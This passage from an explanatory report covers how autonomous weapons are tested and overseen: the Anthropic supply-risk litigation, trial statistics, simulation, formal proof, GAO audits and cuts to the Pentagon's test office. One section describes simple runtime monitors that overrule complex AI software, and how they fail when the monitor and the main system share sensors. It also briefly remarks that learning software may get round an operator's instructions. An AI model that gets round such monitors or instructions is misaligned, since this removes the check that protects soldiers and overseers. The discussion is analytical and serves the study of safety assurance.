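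Hegseth had also used a second law, from 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that decision. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever.

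The two rulings differ more over officials' motives than over the law. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the first, narrower law. But Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority found that they had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the judges treated the unpredictability as a reason to let the government distrust the supplier.

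The case could discourage other suppliers from objecting to the Pentagon's terms. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation. The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for any commercial technology company that works with the military. The penalty is also much larger than a lost sale. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Everyone in the case agreed that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. That power already discourages suppliers from objecting, and the designation also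 threatens their other business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier is in a safer position if it warns its customer about a use than if it forbids it. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets could give the Pentagon the test results, state plainly what it has not tested, and let the Pentagon decide. That would give soldiers some protection if the officials who received the warning understood it and had the power to delay the weapon.

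## What testing can prove, and what it costs

An official who receives a supplier's test results still has to decide how much they prove. A drone that gets through 300 trials without attacking a friendly vehicle may be very safe, or it may make that mistake once in every 150 engagements on average and have been lucky. How much the results prove depends on how many trials there were, how closely they resembled the war, and whether the drone still runs the same software.

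### From the workbench to the exercise area

Testing the drone that searches a valley for one type of armoured vehicle begins with its separate parts. Engineers chill the processor, shake the autopilot and run the vision model on thousands of pictures. These tests are cheap and can reveal a chip that fails in the cold or a model that confuses two kinds of tank, but not how the parts will behave together.

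The test pictures have to be new to the model, which might otherwise score well because it has memorized its training examples. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires a set of test data that the developers never see, some of which must be unlike anything in the training data.

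Engineers then run the drone's software in a simulated valley. They can change the weather, jam the radio link and park a friendly column beside the enemy thousands of times a night without endangering anyone. But a simulator contains only the problems its designers thought of.

On a test range, the real drone flies at real vehicles with an inert warhead. Range trials reveal what the simulator left out, such as glare on the lens or interference from the drone's own motor. However, the staff are experts and nobody shoots back. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has also reported gaps in the military's ability to test long-range weapons that work together over a network.

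The last tests are trials with troops, in which tired soldiers load the map at night, launch the drone and try to interpret its screen. The Department of Defense wants testers to find out whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something else. Component tests would not have shown that Patriot crews trusted their computer too much. Trials with troops are the most realistic tests and usually the most expensive, so armies run the fewest.

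The 2024 manual mainly covers software that learns from labelled examples, as most vision models do. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, the kinds of software most likely to get round an operator's instructions, until methods for testing them mature.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the drone has the same chance *p* of a serious failure in every trial, and that no trial affects another. It gets through one trial safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

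(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. To estimate the cost of testing, suppose each trial costs $30,000. The drone, which destroys itself, accounts for $20,000, and the rest goes on targets, staff and the range. Suppose also that the team runs 20 trials a day and that the finished fleet will make 10,000 engagements a year.

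| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support | Cost ($ million) | Working days | Failures the fleet could still have each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | 9 | 15 | Up to 100 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 150 | Up to 10 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 1,500 | Up to 1 |

The last column gives the upper bound on the average number of failures a year, and the true number could be zero. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and rules out fewer failures. Going from 300 trials to 3,000 costs $81 million and rules out up to 90 failures a year, or $0.9 million for each. The next step costs $810 million and rules out at most nine more, at $90 million each.

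Reliable drones sometimes fail these tests. A drone that fails on average once in 1,000 engagements has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. After a single failure, the 300 trials support only the claim that the drone's failure rate is below 1 in 63.

Advanced systems often get far fewer real trials. The US Air Force has a modified F-16, the X-62A, that AI software can fly. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights with a live infrared sensor. Even if all 27 went perfectly, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 9. The flights usefully demonstrated that the software could do the job, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail.

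Trials alone also cannot confirm the level of safety an army might reasonably want. In the earlier example of a buyer's decision, the best policy for everyone left a 1 per cent risk of one serious failure during the drone's service. If the fleet made 10,000 engagements a year for ten years, that risk would equal about one failure per 10 million engagements. Testers would need 30 million trials without a failure to confirm that rate, which would cost $900 billion.

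Civilian engineers have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a self-driving car might have to drive 844 million miles without a failure to show that it is twice as safe as a human driver. This figure comes from the 3/*n* rule, with the distance doubled as a safety margin. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

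The rule can be too pessimistic because it ignores what testers know from sources other than the trials. Suppose experience with a similar drone makes them 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, with a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 50. After only 100 clean trials, the chance that the failure rate is 1 in 50 falls below 2 per cent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) recommends a cautious version of this method for claims of high reliability, in which testers state only the beliefs they can justify and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. It is hard to get an impartial estimate to replace the 90 per cent in this example, because the supplier usually knows most about the drone and has an interest in a high figure.

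Ashmore, who worked at Britain's defence research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can put a number on software reliability in some useful cases but probably not in all. For a drone, an ordinary test budget is enough to show that the probability of failure is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs either an enormous budget or some other kind of evidence.

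### Why the true rate may be worse

Even the modest claims in the table depend on the war resembling the trials, and an enemy will try to make sure it does not. Suppose a false navigation signal sends the drone back towards its own lines, and testers included such a signal in one trial in a hundred. An enemy who discovers this weakness will transmit the signal every day. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert write in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that troops have already found out too late that an AI guidance system failed under jamming. Schmidt and Guertin used to run the Pentagon's operational test office.

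The trials are not independent either. The 300 in the table take 15 days, with 20 trials a day in the same valley, and each day's trials share the same weather. If the weather decides whether all 20 succeed or fail, the testers have only 15 independent results, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 5. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that even for self-driving cars, independence is at best an approximation, because one decision is often linked to the next.

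Learned software makes this worse because every copy has the same flaws. If a vision model mistakes snow-covered friendly vehicles for hostile ones, every drone in the fleet will make that mistake, whereas a worn bearing affects only one drone. Suppose it snows on one day in 200. There is a 93 per cent chance that none of the 15 test days is snowy, so the drone will probably pass. The fleet will then have about 50 failures a year, which is within the "up to 100" that the trials allowed. But they will all happen on the one or two snowy days, before anyone can warn the other units.

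Poor records can also hide the failures that matter. A log may list four wrong decisions in 50,000 without showing whether the weapon missed four enemies, which would be a nuisance, or attacked four friendly vehicles, which would be a scandal. Salako and Muhammad found that analysts who use such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Recording the type of each failure during a trial takes little effort, and it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

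### When the software changes

The Air Force flew the X-62A on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, Edwards Air Force Base reported. That is a good way to develop an aircraft, but it means the flights did not test one fixed system.

Strictly, the count of clean trials returns to zero whenever the software changes. An army that updated its drones every two weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, and repeated the 300 trials each time, would spend $234 million a year on trials. Repeating only the trials that the change could have affected would make more sense. With ordinary code, engineers can often trace which functions a change touches. But retraining a vision model can alter millions of numbers at once, and a model that learns to recognise a new tank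 may get worse at recognising an old truck. The Department of Defense warns its testers that training can even produce different models from the same data.

Statisticians can apply evidence from an old version to a new one. Salako and Muhammad describe research that does this by assuming the change was an improvement, but the new trials were meant to check that assumption.

AI now writes much of the code as well, so changes arrive faster. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) sets out new procedures that took effect on 8 September 2026. They class AI-generated code as "unverified input" and require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. The code must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as code written by people, and developers remain accountable for it. Teams must also record which AI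 models and important datasets they used to generate or test the software.

For software that itself uses AI, such as a drone's vision model, the procedures require officials to set measurable performance standards, check that the software meets them before deployment and keep monitoring it in operation. Each project sets its own standards, so a project that never counts attacks on friendly vehicles could still comply. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that the same document presents AI as a way to deliver software faster.

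Human approval is a sensible requirement, but its value depends on how much time the reviewer has. Someone who reads 200 lines of code an hour would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to read 100,000 lines. A team with a two-week deadline will be tempted to approve the code without reading it properly. The procedures also exclude software that the department develops with its research and prototype budgets, until that software moves into a purchasing programme or operational use. By then, developers will have made many of a new weapon's basic design choices.

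### Checking the simulator

A million simulated engagements may cost less than a day of testing on the range. If none of them fails, the 3/*n* rule gives a failure rate below 3 in a million, but that figure applies only to the simulated drone.

Testers therefore have to compare the simulator with reality. Suppose they run 50 engagements both ways and all the results match. By the same rule, the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 6 per cent of engagements, so testers can claim only that the real drone's failure rate is below about 6 per cent, however many simulated runs they do. The 50 live trials alone would have supported that claim. Simulation can support a stronger one only if engineers understand why the simulator matches reality and have good reason to expect it to do so in untried conditions. Simulation is more useful for finding failures and deciding which live trials are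 worth paying for.

The F-35 fighter shows both the value of a good simulator and the difficulty of building one. The Pentagon needed the Joint Simulation Environment to test the aircraft in combat too dangerous or expensive to stage on a range. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the builders underestimated the task, and the programme abandoned the first design and started again. The second version set a standard for validated simulation and allowed the F-35 to enter full-rate production. But it was ready only after factories had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the faults the tests revealed were more expensive to fix.

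The X-62A team had an easier time. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported no major problems when AI software trained in simulation first flew the real aircraft, although some results differed from the simulation. The team expected these differences and could learn from them quickly because it had an aircraft to test on. DOT&E likewise says that testers must combine digital models with live data. A slightly wrong simulator can do more harm than having none, because officials can use it to justify cancelling the live trials that would have shown the error.

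### Looking for failures on purpose

Testers who choose conditions at random spend most of their money on easy ones. Suppose the drone attacks friendly vehicles only when there is both snow on the ground and netting over the vehicle, and each occurs independently in one engagement in 50. The two occur together in one engagement in 2,500, so the testers would need about 7,500 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

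Testers can do much better by deliberately looking for faults. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as snow, netting, dusk and jamming, have 1,024 possible combinations. Six well-chosen trials can cover every pair of conditions in all four ways: both present, both absent, and each without the other. If a fault appears whenever snow and netting coincide, those six trials will reveal it. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual names this method, combinatorial testing, along with fuzz testing, which feeds software random and unexpected inputs.

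The net test of the Mark 14 torpedo worked on the same principle, with a single trial aimed at a suspected fault.

In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, researchers tested a program, fixed each bug they found and measured how often the program still failed. Over the first six bugs, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. But the remaining bugs showed up less often and were harder to find. If the trend had continued, researchers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that a flight control system needs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. A weapon does not need to be that reliable, so a few rounds of testing and repair are usually worth the money.

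A deliberate search for failures does not give a failure rate. A drone that fails in two of six deliberately difficult trials won't necessarily fail in a third of real engagements. A drone that passes all six may still fail under a condition nobody thought to test.

### Proving one thing about the software

Trials can sample only some of the situations a drone might meet, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them if the property is narrow enough to state exactly. For instance, engineers might prove that the software never arms the warhead while the drone's recorded position is outside a box on the map. They describe the program and the rule in a formal language, and a computer checks that no possible input can make the program break the rule.

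DARPA tried this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme. Engineers rebuilt the software for an uncrewed Boeing helicopter, the Little Bird, around an operating-system core that researchers had proved correct against its specification. DARPA then gave hackers access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, but they failed to take over the rest.

The NASA researchers Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. A supplier that has already finished its drone may have to rewrite much of the code before proof is practical, which it will not do unless the contract pays for it.

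A proof also holds only if its assumptions are true. The proof about the box concerns the drone's recorded position. If a false signal shifts that position by three kilometres, the drone can arm itself over its own troops without breaking the rule. Nobody can yet write down exactly what a friendly vehicle looks like to a camera, so engineers cannot prove that a drone will never attack one.

### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

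Engineers can also accept that they will never fully understand the complex software, and run a simple monitor alongside it. The monitor checks each proposed action against a few rules and, if the action breaks one, switches control to a safe routine such as climbing away. The monitor is small enough to test thoroughly and perhaps to prove correct. It can also stay the same when the complex software changes, so the evidence that the monitor works still applies after an update.

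The X-62A has such a monitor, a safety trip system that disconnects the AI if the aircraft goes beyond set limits. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said the system let the team update the AI and fly it again within hours, without safety problems. That is good evidence that a monitor can make testing faster and safer. But the X-62A also carried pilots who could take over, and a small drone has no pilot on board.

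A monitor can let a mistaken attack through or cancel a correct one. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 attacks chosen by a drone's main software are mistaken, and the monitor stops 95 per cent of those. Five get through. If the monitor also stops 2 per cent of the correct attacks, it cancels 198 of them. Troops who see it cancel 198 correct attacks to prevent 95 mistaken ones may demand a way to switch it off. Whether they are right depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

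These rates are hard to measure once the monitor has stepped in. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a car brakes and then stays safe, but that does not show it needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and they may get it wrong.

The figure of five errors also holds only if the monitor catches mistakes that the main software misses. If both use the same camera, the same glare can blind both. Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that separately written programs fail independently, at least at the very low failure rates they were considering. A monitor is therefore most useful for rules it can check with other sensors, such as altitude, distance from the launch point or time since the last signal, and least useful for telling friend from enemy.

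### What the auditors found missing

Most of these methods work best when testers join a programme early enough to influence the design and the contract. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a US audit published that December, examined whether Pentagon policy made this happen. The auditors looked for four practices that they had observed in leading companies:

- involving testers early
- testing in repeated cycles
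- using digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular product
- collecting feedback from users throughout

The policies for software programmes and urgent purchases included some of this. The policies for major weapons programmes and for the middle tier of acquisition, a rapid pathway that skips some of the usual steps, largely did not. Those two routes account for most weapons spending. The armed services' own policies added little. The auditors examined eight programmes more closely and found that nearly half of the programme offices had not asked testers for advice when they planned the purchase.

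Air Force testers told GAO that they depend on purchasing officials to obtain the contractor's data and models for simulation, and that this had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said the system gives programme managers no incentive to contact them early, and that many managers postpone testing while they deal with other problems. GAO also found that tests are often blamed for delays when they have only shown that the original plan was too optimistic.

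The audit was about delivering weapons faster and did not measure the safety of any autonomous weapon. Some programmes may also do more than policy requires. But the audit's findings make it harder to blame testing for slowing the Pentagon down, since an early test could have prevented some of the delay.

The auditors made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy to plan for regular feedback from users during testing. All 13 were still open in March 2026, according to GAO, and officials expected to finish the last of their scheduled policy changes by January 2028. An army that updated its drones every two weeks would issue more than 40 new versions between those two dates.

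### Testing that never stops

Testing could continue for as long as the software keeps changing. The Defense Science Board (2024) called for a shift to continuous development and testing, and the September 2026 procedures tell teams to treat tests as "continuous activities, not final gates".

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, argued that the military could field weapons faster and make them safer by releasing small updates, letting operators try them against AI-generated scenarios, and keeping proven systems alongside the new ones so that it could reverse a bad change. They also argued that skipping tests can delay a weapon's use, because commanders hesitate to rely on something whose limits nobody has explained to them.

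As former test directors, they naturally favor testing, but they were frank about its difficulties. They wrote that few projects have managed realistic operational testing with automated methods, and that the Pentagon was cutting its human testers before the tools to replace them were ready. Their proposal also turns front-line units into "living testbeds". That is reasonable for a fault that makes a drone fly home early, but not for one that makes it attack its own column, because the soldiers would discover that fault by being hit.

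An army could reduce this danger by making a soldier confirm every target at first. If a drone proposed a friendly vehicle, the soldier would refuse and the drone would record the mistake. A fleet that makes 10,000 engagements a year would reach 3,000 engagements in less than four months. If the drones had proposed no friendly vehicles by then, the army could claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for little more than the cost of keeping records, instead of $90 million. Salako and Muhammad describe similar research on self-driving cars, in which engineers expand a car's use in stages as evidence of safe driving builds up.

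This method works only if soldiers check the targets properly and the radio link holds. The army therefore learns least about how the drone behaves under heavy jamming.

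## Who checks a weapon before it is fielded

Before soldiers get a new drone, somebody has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Even hundreds of trials won't protect soldiers if that person has too much to lose by rejecting the drone. Officials who chose the drone are badly placed to make the decision because they will look foolish if it fails.

### Why a buyer's own testers may go easy

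The US armed services have agencies that run operational tests, separate from the offices that buy weapons. But the testers belong to the service that wants the weapon. Their next posting depends on senior officers who may have promised the weapon to Congress, and a harsh report can lose the service funding to a rival service. A test director can go easy on a weapon without lying, for example by postponing a trial because of snow, blaming a miss on the target, or letting the manufacturer's engineers adjust the software the night before.

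Choices like these make a pass less informative. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new drone designs have a serious fault, and that every sound design passes. If a strict tester passes 6 of the 30 faulty designs, about 8 per cent of the designs that reach the troops are faulty. If a lenient tester passes 18, the share is about 20 per cent. The commander who receives the drone is told only that it passed, so cannot tell how strict the tester was.

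Congress responded to this problem in 1983 by creating the operational test office. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace the office to scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York gun, and note that the Senate backed it 91 to 5 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

The M16 jammed in firefights in Vietnam in the 1960s, and some soldiers died while trying to clear it. The Army had sent the rifle there with too few cleaning kits. It had also switched to a different gunpowder after the rifle's early trials, so those trials had not tested the rifle with the ammunition that soldiers used in combat.

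The Sergeant York was closer to an autonomous weapon. It was an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, with a radar and computer that ranked targets and aimed the barrels. According to an often repeated press account, the gun swung towards the reviewing stand at a demonstration in 1982, and the visiting officers dived for cover. The manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, reportedly blamed water that had got into the electronics when someone washed the vehicle. That same year, under an accelerated plan, the Army ordered production before thorough testing had finished. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun in 1985, after further tests and about $1.8 billion of spending. By then the new office had been created, partly because of the gun, which became one of its first cases.

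### What the operational test office can and cannot do

Congress tried to give the office's director some protection from the people who want a weapon. Under *10 U.S.C. § 139*, the president appoints a civilian to the post with the Senate's consent, based solely on fitness for the job and without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director but has to give both houses of Congress the reasons. The statute also lets the director take a concern directly to the defense secretary without any other official's approval, so a general who dislikes a test result cannot stop the director from reporting it.

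A second law, 10 U.S.C. § 4171, gives the tests some force by barring major weapons programmes from going beyond low-rate production until they have completed initial operational testing. Low-rate production can still yield many weapons, as it did for the F-35.

The services run the tests. The director's office approves the test plans of the programmes it oversees, watches the trials and reports on them to the secretary and Congress. It cannot veto a weapon, and the secretary may go ahead with one despite a bad report. The office mainly makes bad results hard to hide, so officials expect to bear more of the blame for a later accident.

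An independent tester who is blamed for missed faults but not for delays will ask for too many trials, so Hegseth's complaint about excessive testing oversight could be right in some cases.

### Approval under Directive 3000.09

The test office handles all kinds of weapons. Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons, once before development and again before deployment. A 2023 official account on the DoD ManTech site describes this review as "something more" than the testing and oversight that all weapons get.

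A programme must first establish whether its weapon needs the review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are weapons such as jammers that disable equipment without physical force. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend uncrewed vehicles, or if they defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack and target equipment rather than people. Cyber weapons fall outside the directive altogether, as Michael Horowitz confirmed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

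The squad's drone that searches a valley for one type of vehicle fits none of these exemptions, so it needs the review. The exemption for defensive weapons is hard to justify on safety grounds. It would probably cover a Patriot battery guarding an air base in automatic mode, yet Patriots are the best-documented case of such a weapon killing its own side. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, but the Patriot had gone through both before those deaths.

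For a weapon that does need senior review, the U.S. Department of Defense requires two rounds of approval:

| Stage | Who must approve | What the programme must show |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design lets people exercise appropriate judgment over force. It keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator. It limits the risk of unintended attacks and tampering. There is a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review. |
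| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Realistic tests, including enemy interference, have shown that the weapon is reliable enough. Trained operators can understand its controls. Training and tactics are ready. Lawyers have completed a final review. |

A working group of officials from across the department helps prepare these decisions. The directive requires stronger evidence when an unintended attack could do more harm, but it sets no acceptable failure rate. Three officials could therefore reasonably disagree about whether 300 trials without a failure are enough.

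The deputy secretary of defense can waive all of this except the legal review "in cases of urgent military need". That fits the case for accepting more risk in wartime, but it also means that people are most likely to skip the other checks when they are most rushed.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how well the process works, because there is little sign that anyone has used it. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The trade publication Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with lethal force, or the department had waived the review for any that did. The first explanation is quite plausible for those years, and would mean the process was untried. Programmes may also have designed their weapons to stay within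 an exemption. That could be a success for the directive if it kept a human choosing the targets, or a failure if it changed only the weapon's classification. Congress has since required an annual report on approvals and deployments, which should eventually help settle this.

Everyone who signs is a political appointee or senior officer who answers to the defense secretary. That is a weakness when the secretary has told the department that speed wins. Unlike the test director, none of them has the right to have their dismissal explained to Congress. Two of the three offices involved at each stage also exist to develop, buy or plan for weapons.

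This section describes the approvals in the 2023 version of the directive, but the rules may soon change. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, ending on 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Yearly reviews make sense for technology that changes this fast, but they also give officials who find the approvals inconvenient a regular chance to weaken them.

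### The legal review

The deputy secretary can waive every step except the legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a similar review. When a state that has joined the protocol develops or acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974.

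More than 170 states have joined the protocol. Researchers trying to count those with a regular review procedure have usually found about twenty or fewer. The true number may be higher, because the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews or even to announce that they hold them. No international body checks the results, so a state's lawyers judge a weapon that their own government wants.

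Even a thorough legal review gives an army's own soldiers only indirect protection. The lawyers ask whether a weapon causes needless suffering and whether its users can aim it at military targets and spare civilians. An army that accidentally hits its own troops has not usually broken the law of war, so a drone could pass the review and still endanger the squad that launches it.

The two questions share some evidence. Lawyers cannot say whether a drone distinguishes a tank from a bus unless testers have measured it, and testers could use the same trials to measure whether it distinguishes friendly tanks from hostile ones. A lawyer who insists on seeing the results before signing can force a programme to run trials it would otherwise have skipped. But few lawyers can tell whether a set of test pictures is representative, so they depend on the testers, as commanders do. There is also no settled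 answer to how much a weapon's software has to change before it counts as new and needs another review.

### Fewer people to check

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. He also ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026). The number of posts recovered to 45 by that September. GAO published a breakdown in June 2026:

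| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first column adds up to only 89 posts. The other 37 were probably in two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies. The office has rebuilt its cyber and space staff fastest. Land warfare, the area most relevant to a squad with a drone, had 19 posts before the order and has 5 now.

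The cut was very large, though it removed fewer people than posts because only 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In his memo, quoted in the same article, Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not support speed or efficiency, and that he expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

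The services already run the tests, and a second group of officials watches them because the services may be lenient. The argument about redundancy has some merit, but the duplication is wasteful only if the services' testers would reach the same verdict with nobody watching. Warren and Norcross asked the Pentagon for the analysis behind the decision and the savings estimate, and wrote that as of May 2026 it had provided no justification.

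In the earlier example, one serious drone failure cost all parties a total of $200 million. If the savings are $300 million a year, the functions that Hegseth removed would have had to prevent three such failures every two years to pay for themselves. That is a demanding standard for drones alone, but the office also oversaw fighters, ships and missiles. The savings are about 0.6 per cent of the $53.6 billion that officials requested for Drone Dominance.

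The office also oversees fewer programmes now. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and that the office had decided some no longer needed oversight. Only the last reason may reflect the staff cuts, because an office with a third of its former posts cannot oversee as many programmes.

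Even with the shorter list, each person has more work. The office had about 2.1 programmes for each authorised post before the order and has about 3.8 now. These posts include administrative staff, so the action officers, who assess the weapons, each handle more than that on average. They told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because the contract for managing the database had stopped. Electronic warfare, which includes jamming, is one of the fields where the office now lacks experts. It is more likely to cause problems for drones than for most other weapons.

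GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity and increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. The auditors did not identify a weapon that had done so, which limits the evidence. But an undocumented shortfall would be difficult for an auditor to find, and an accident could well be the first sign of it.

The office has the least coverage of the rapid pathway, called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active programmes there, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The law does not explicitly require the office to cover this pathway. Action officers told the auditors they were concerned that the services could use it to avoid operational tests and live-fire tests (shooting at a weapon to see how it and its crew survive). GAO's *Weapon Systems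 Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon has increased its use of the middle tier. If that continues, the office will oversee a smaller share of new weapons even if nobody cuts it again.

Outsiders also see less. The office had published unclassified annual reports for decades, but by 31 July 2026 they were no longer on its website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that congressional leaders were demanding an explanation. The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress, but soldiers, allied buyers and reporters also used the public reports. Without them, future buyers are less likely to hear about a supplier's failures, so the supplier has less reason to fear for its reputation.

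### What Congress has tried to restore

Congress had already responded to the first round of cuts by requiring the secretary, in the defence act for 2026, to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Liang reported that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would nevertheless cut the office's funding by two-thirds. That request complies with the act only if the office can do its duties with a third of the money, and GAO's audit suggests that it was already struggling.

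The negotiated text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), goes into more detail, and three of its sections relate to testing.

Section 212 concerns the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The reorganisation had abolished the senior civilian deputy posts, roughly equal in rank to a two-star general, and given their duties to lower-ranking staff. In June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) proposed to require enough deputies to supervise the office's work, all from the senior grade. Rank matters because a general can more easily ignore a junior official who reports that a weapon has failed. The section's later title adds the annual reports, evidently in response to their removal.

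Section 217 provides for a repository and regional test hubs. In the June version, the repository is a directory of places where the military and its suppliers can test weapons, including private ranges, with contact details for booking. This could shorten the wait for a range. The repository is not the database of test results that GAO suggested lawmakers consider, so by itself it would not help the office keep access to evidence when a contract lapses. The hubs could matter more for drones, because under the June text officials would consider whether a location allows realistic threats and weather.

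Section 218 would change an existing requirement for an alternative testing route for certain programmes. The Senate's version had a section with the same title, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. Section 218 is the hardest of the three to judge, because a quicker route with independent testers could suit drones very well, while one that relied on companies' own results, as senators proposed in 2025, would bring back the problem the 1983 law was meant to solve.

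None of this was law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The text still needed final votes in both houses and the president's signature. The House had passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, and the Senate's had failed to reach the floor in a vote of 50 to 46, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group that lobbied on the bill.

### A British aircraft and a paper exercise

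Two older cases show what an effective check can look like, and what it usually takes to get one.

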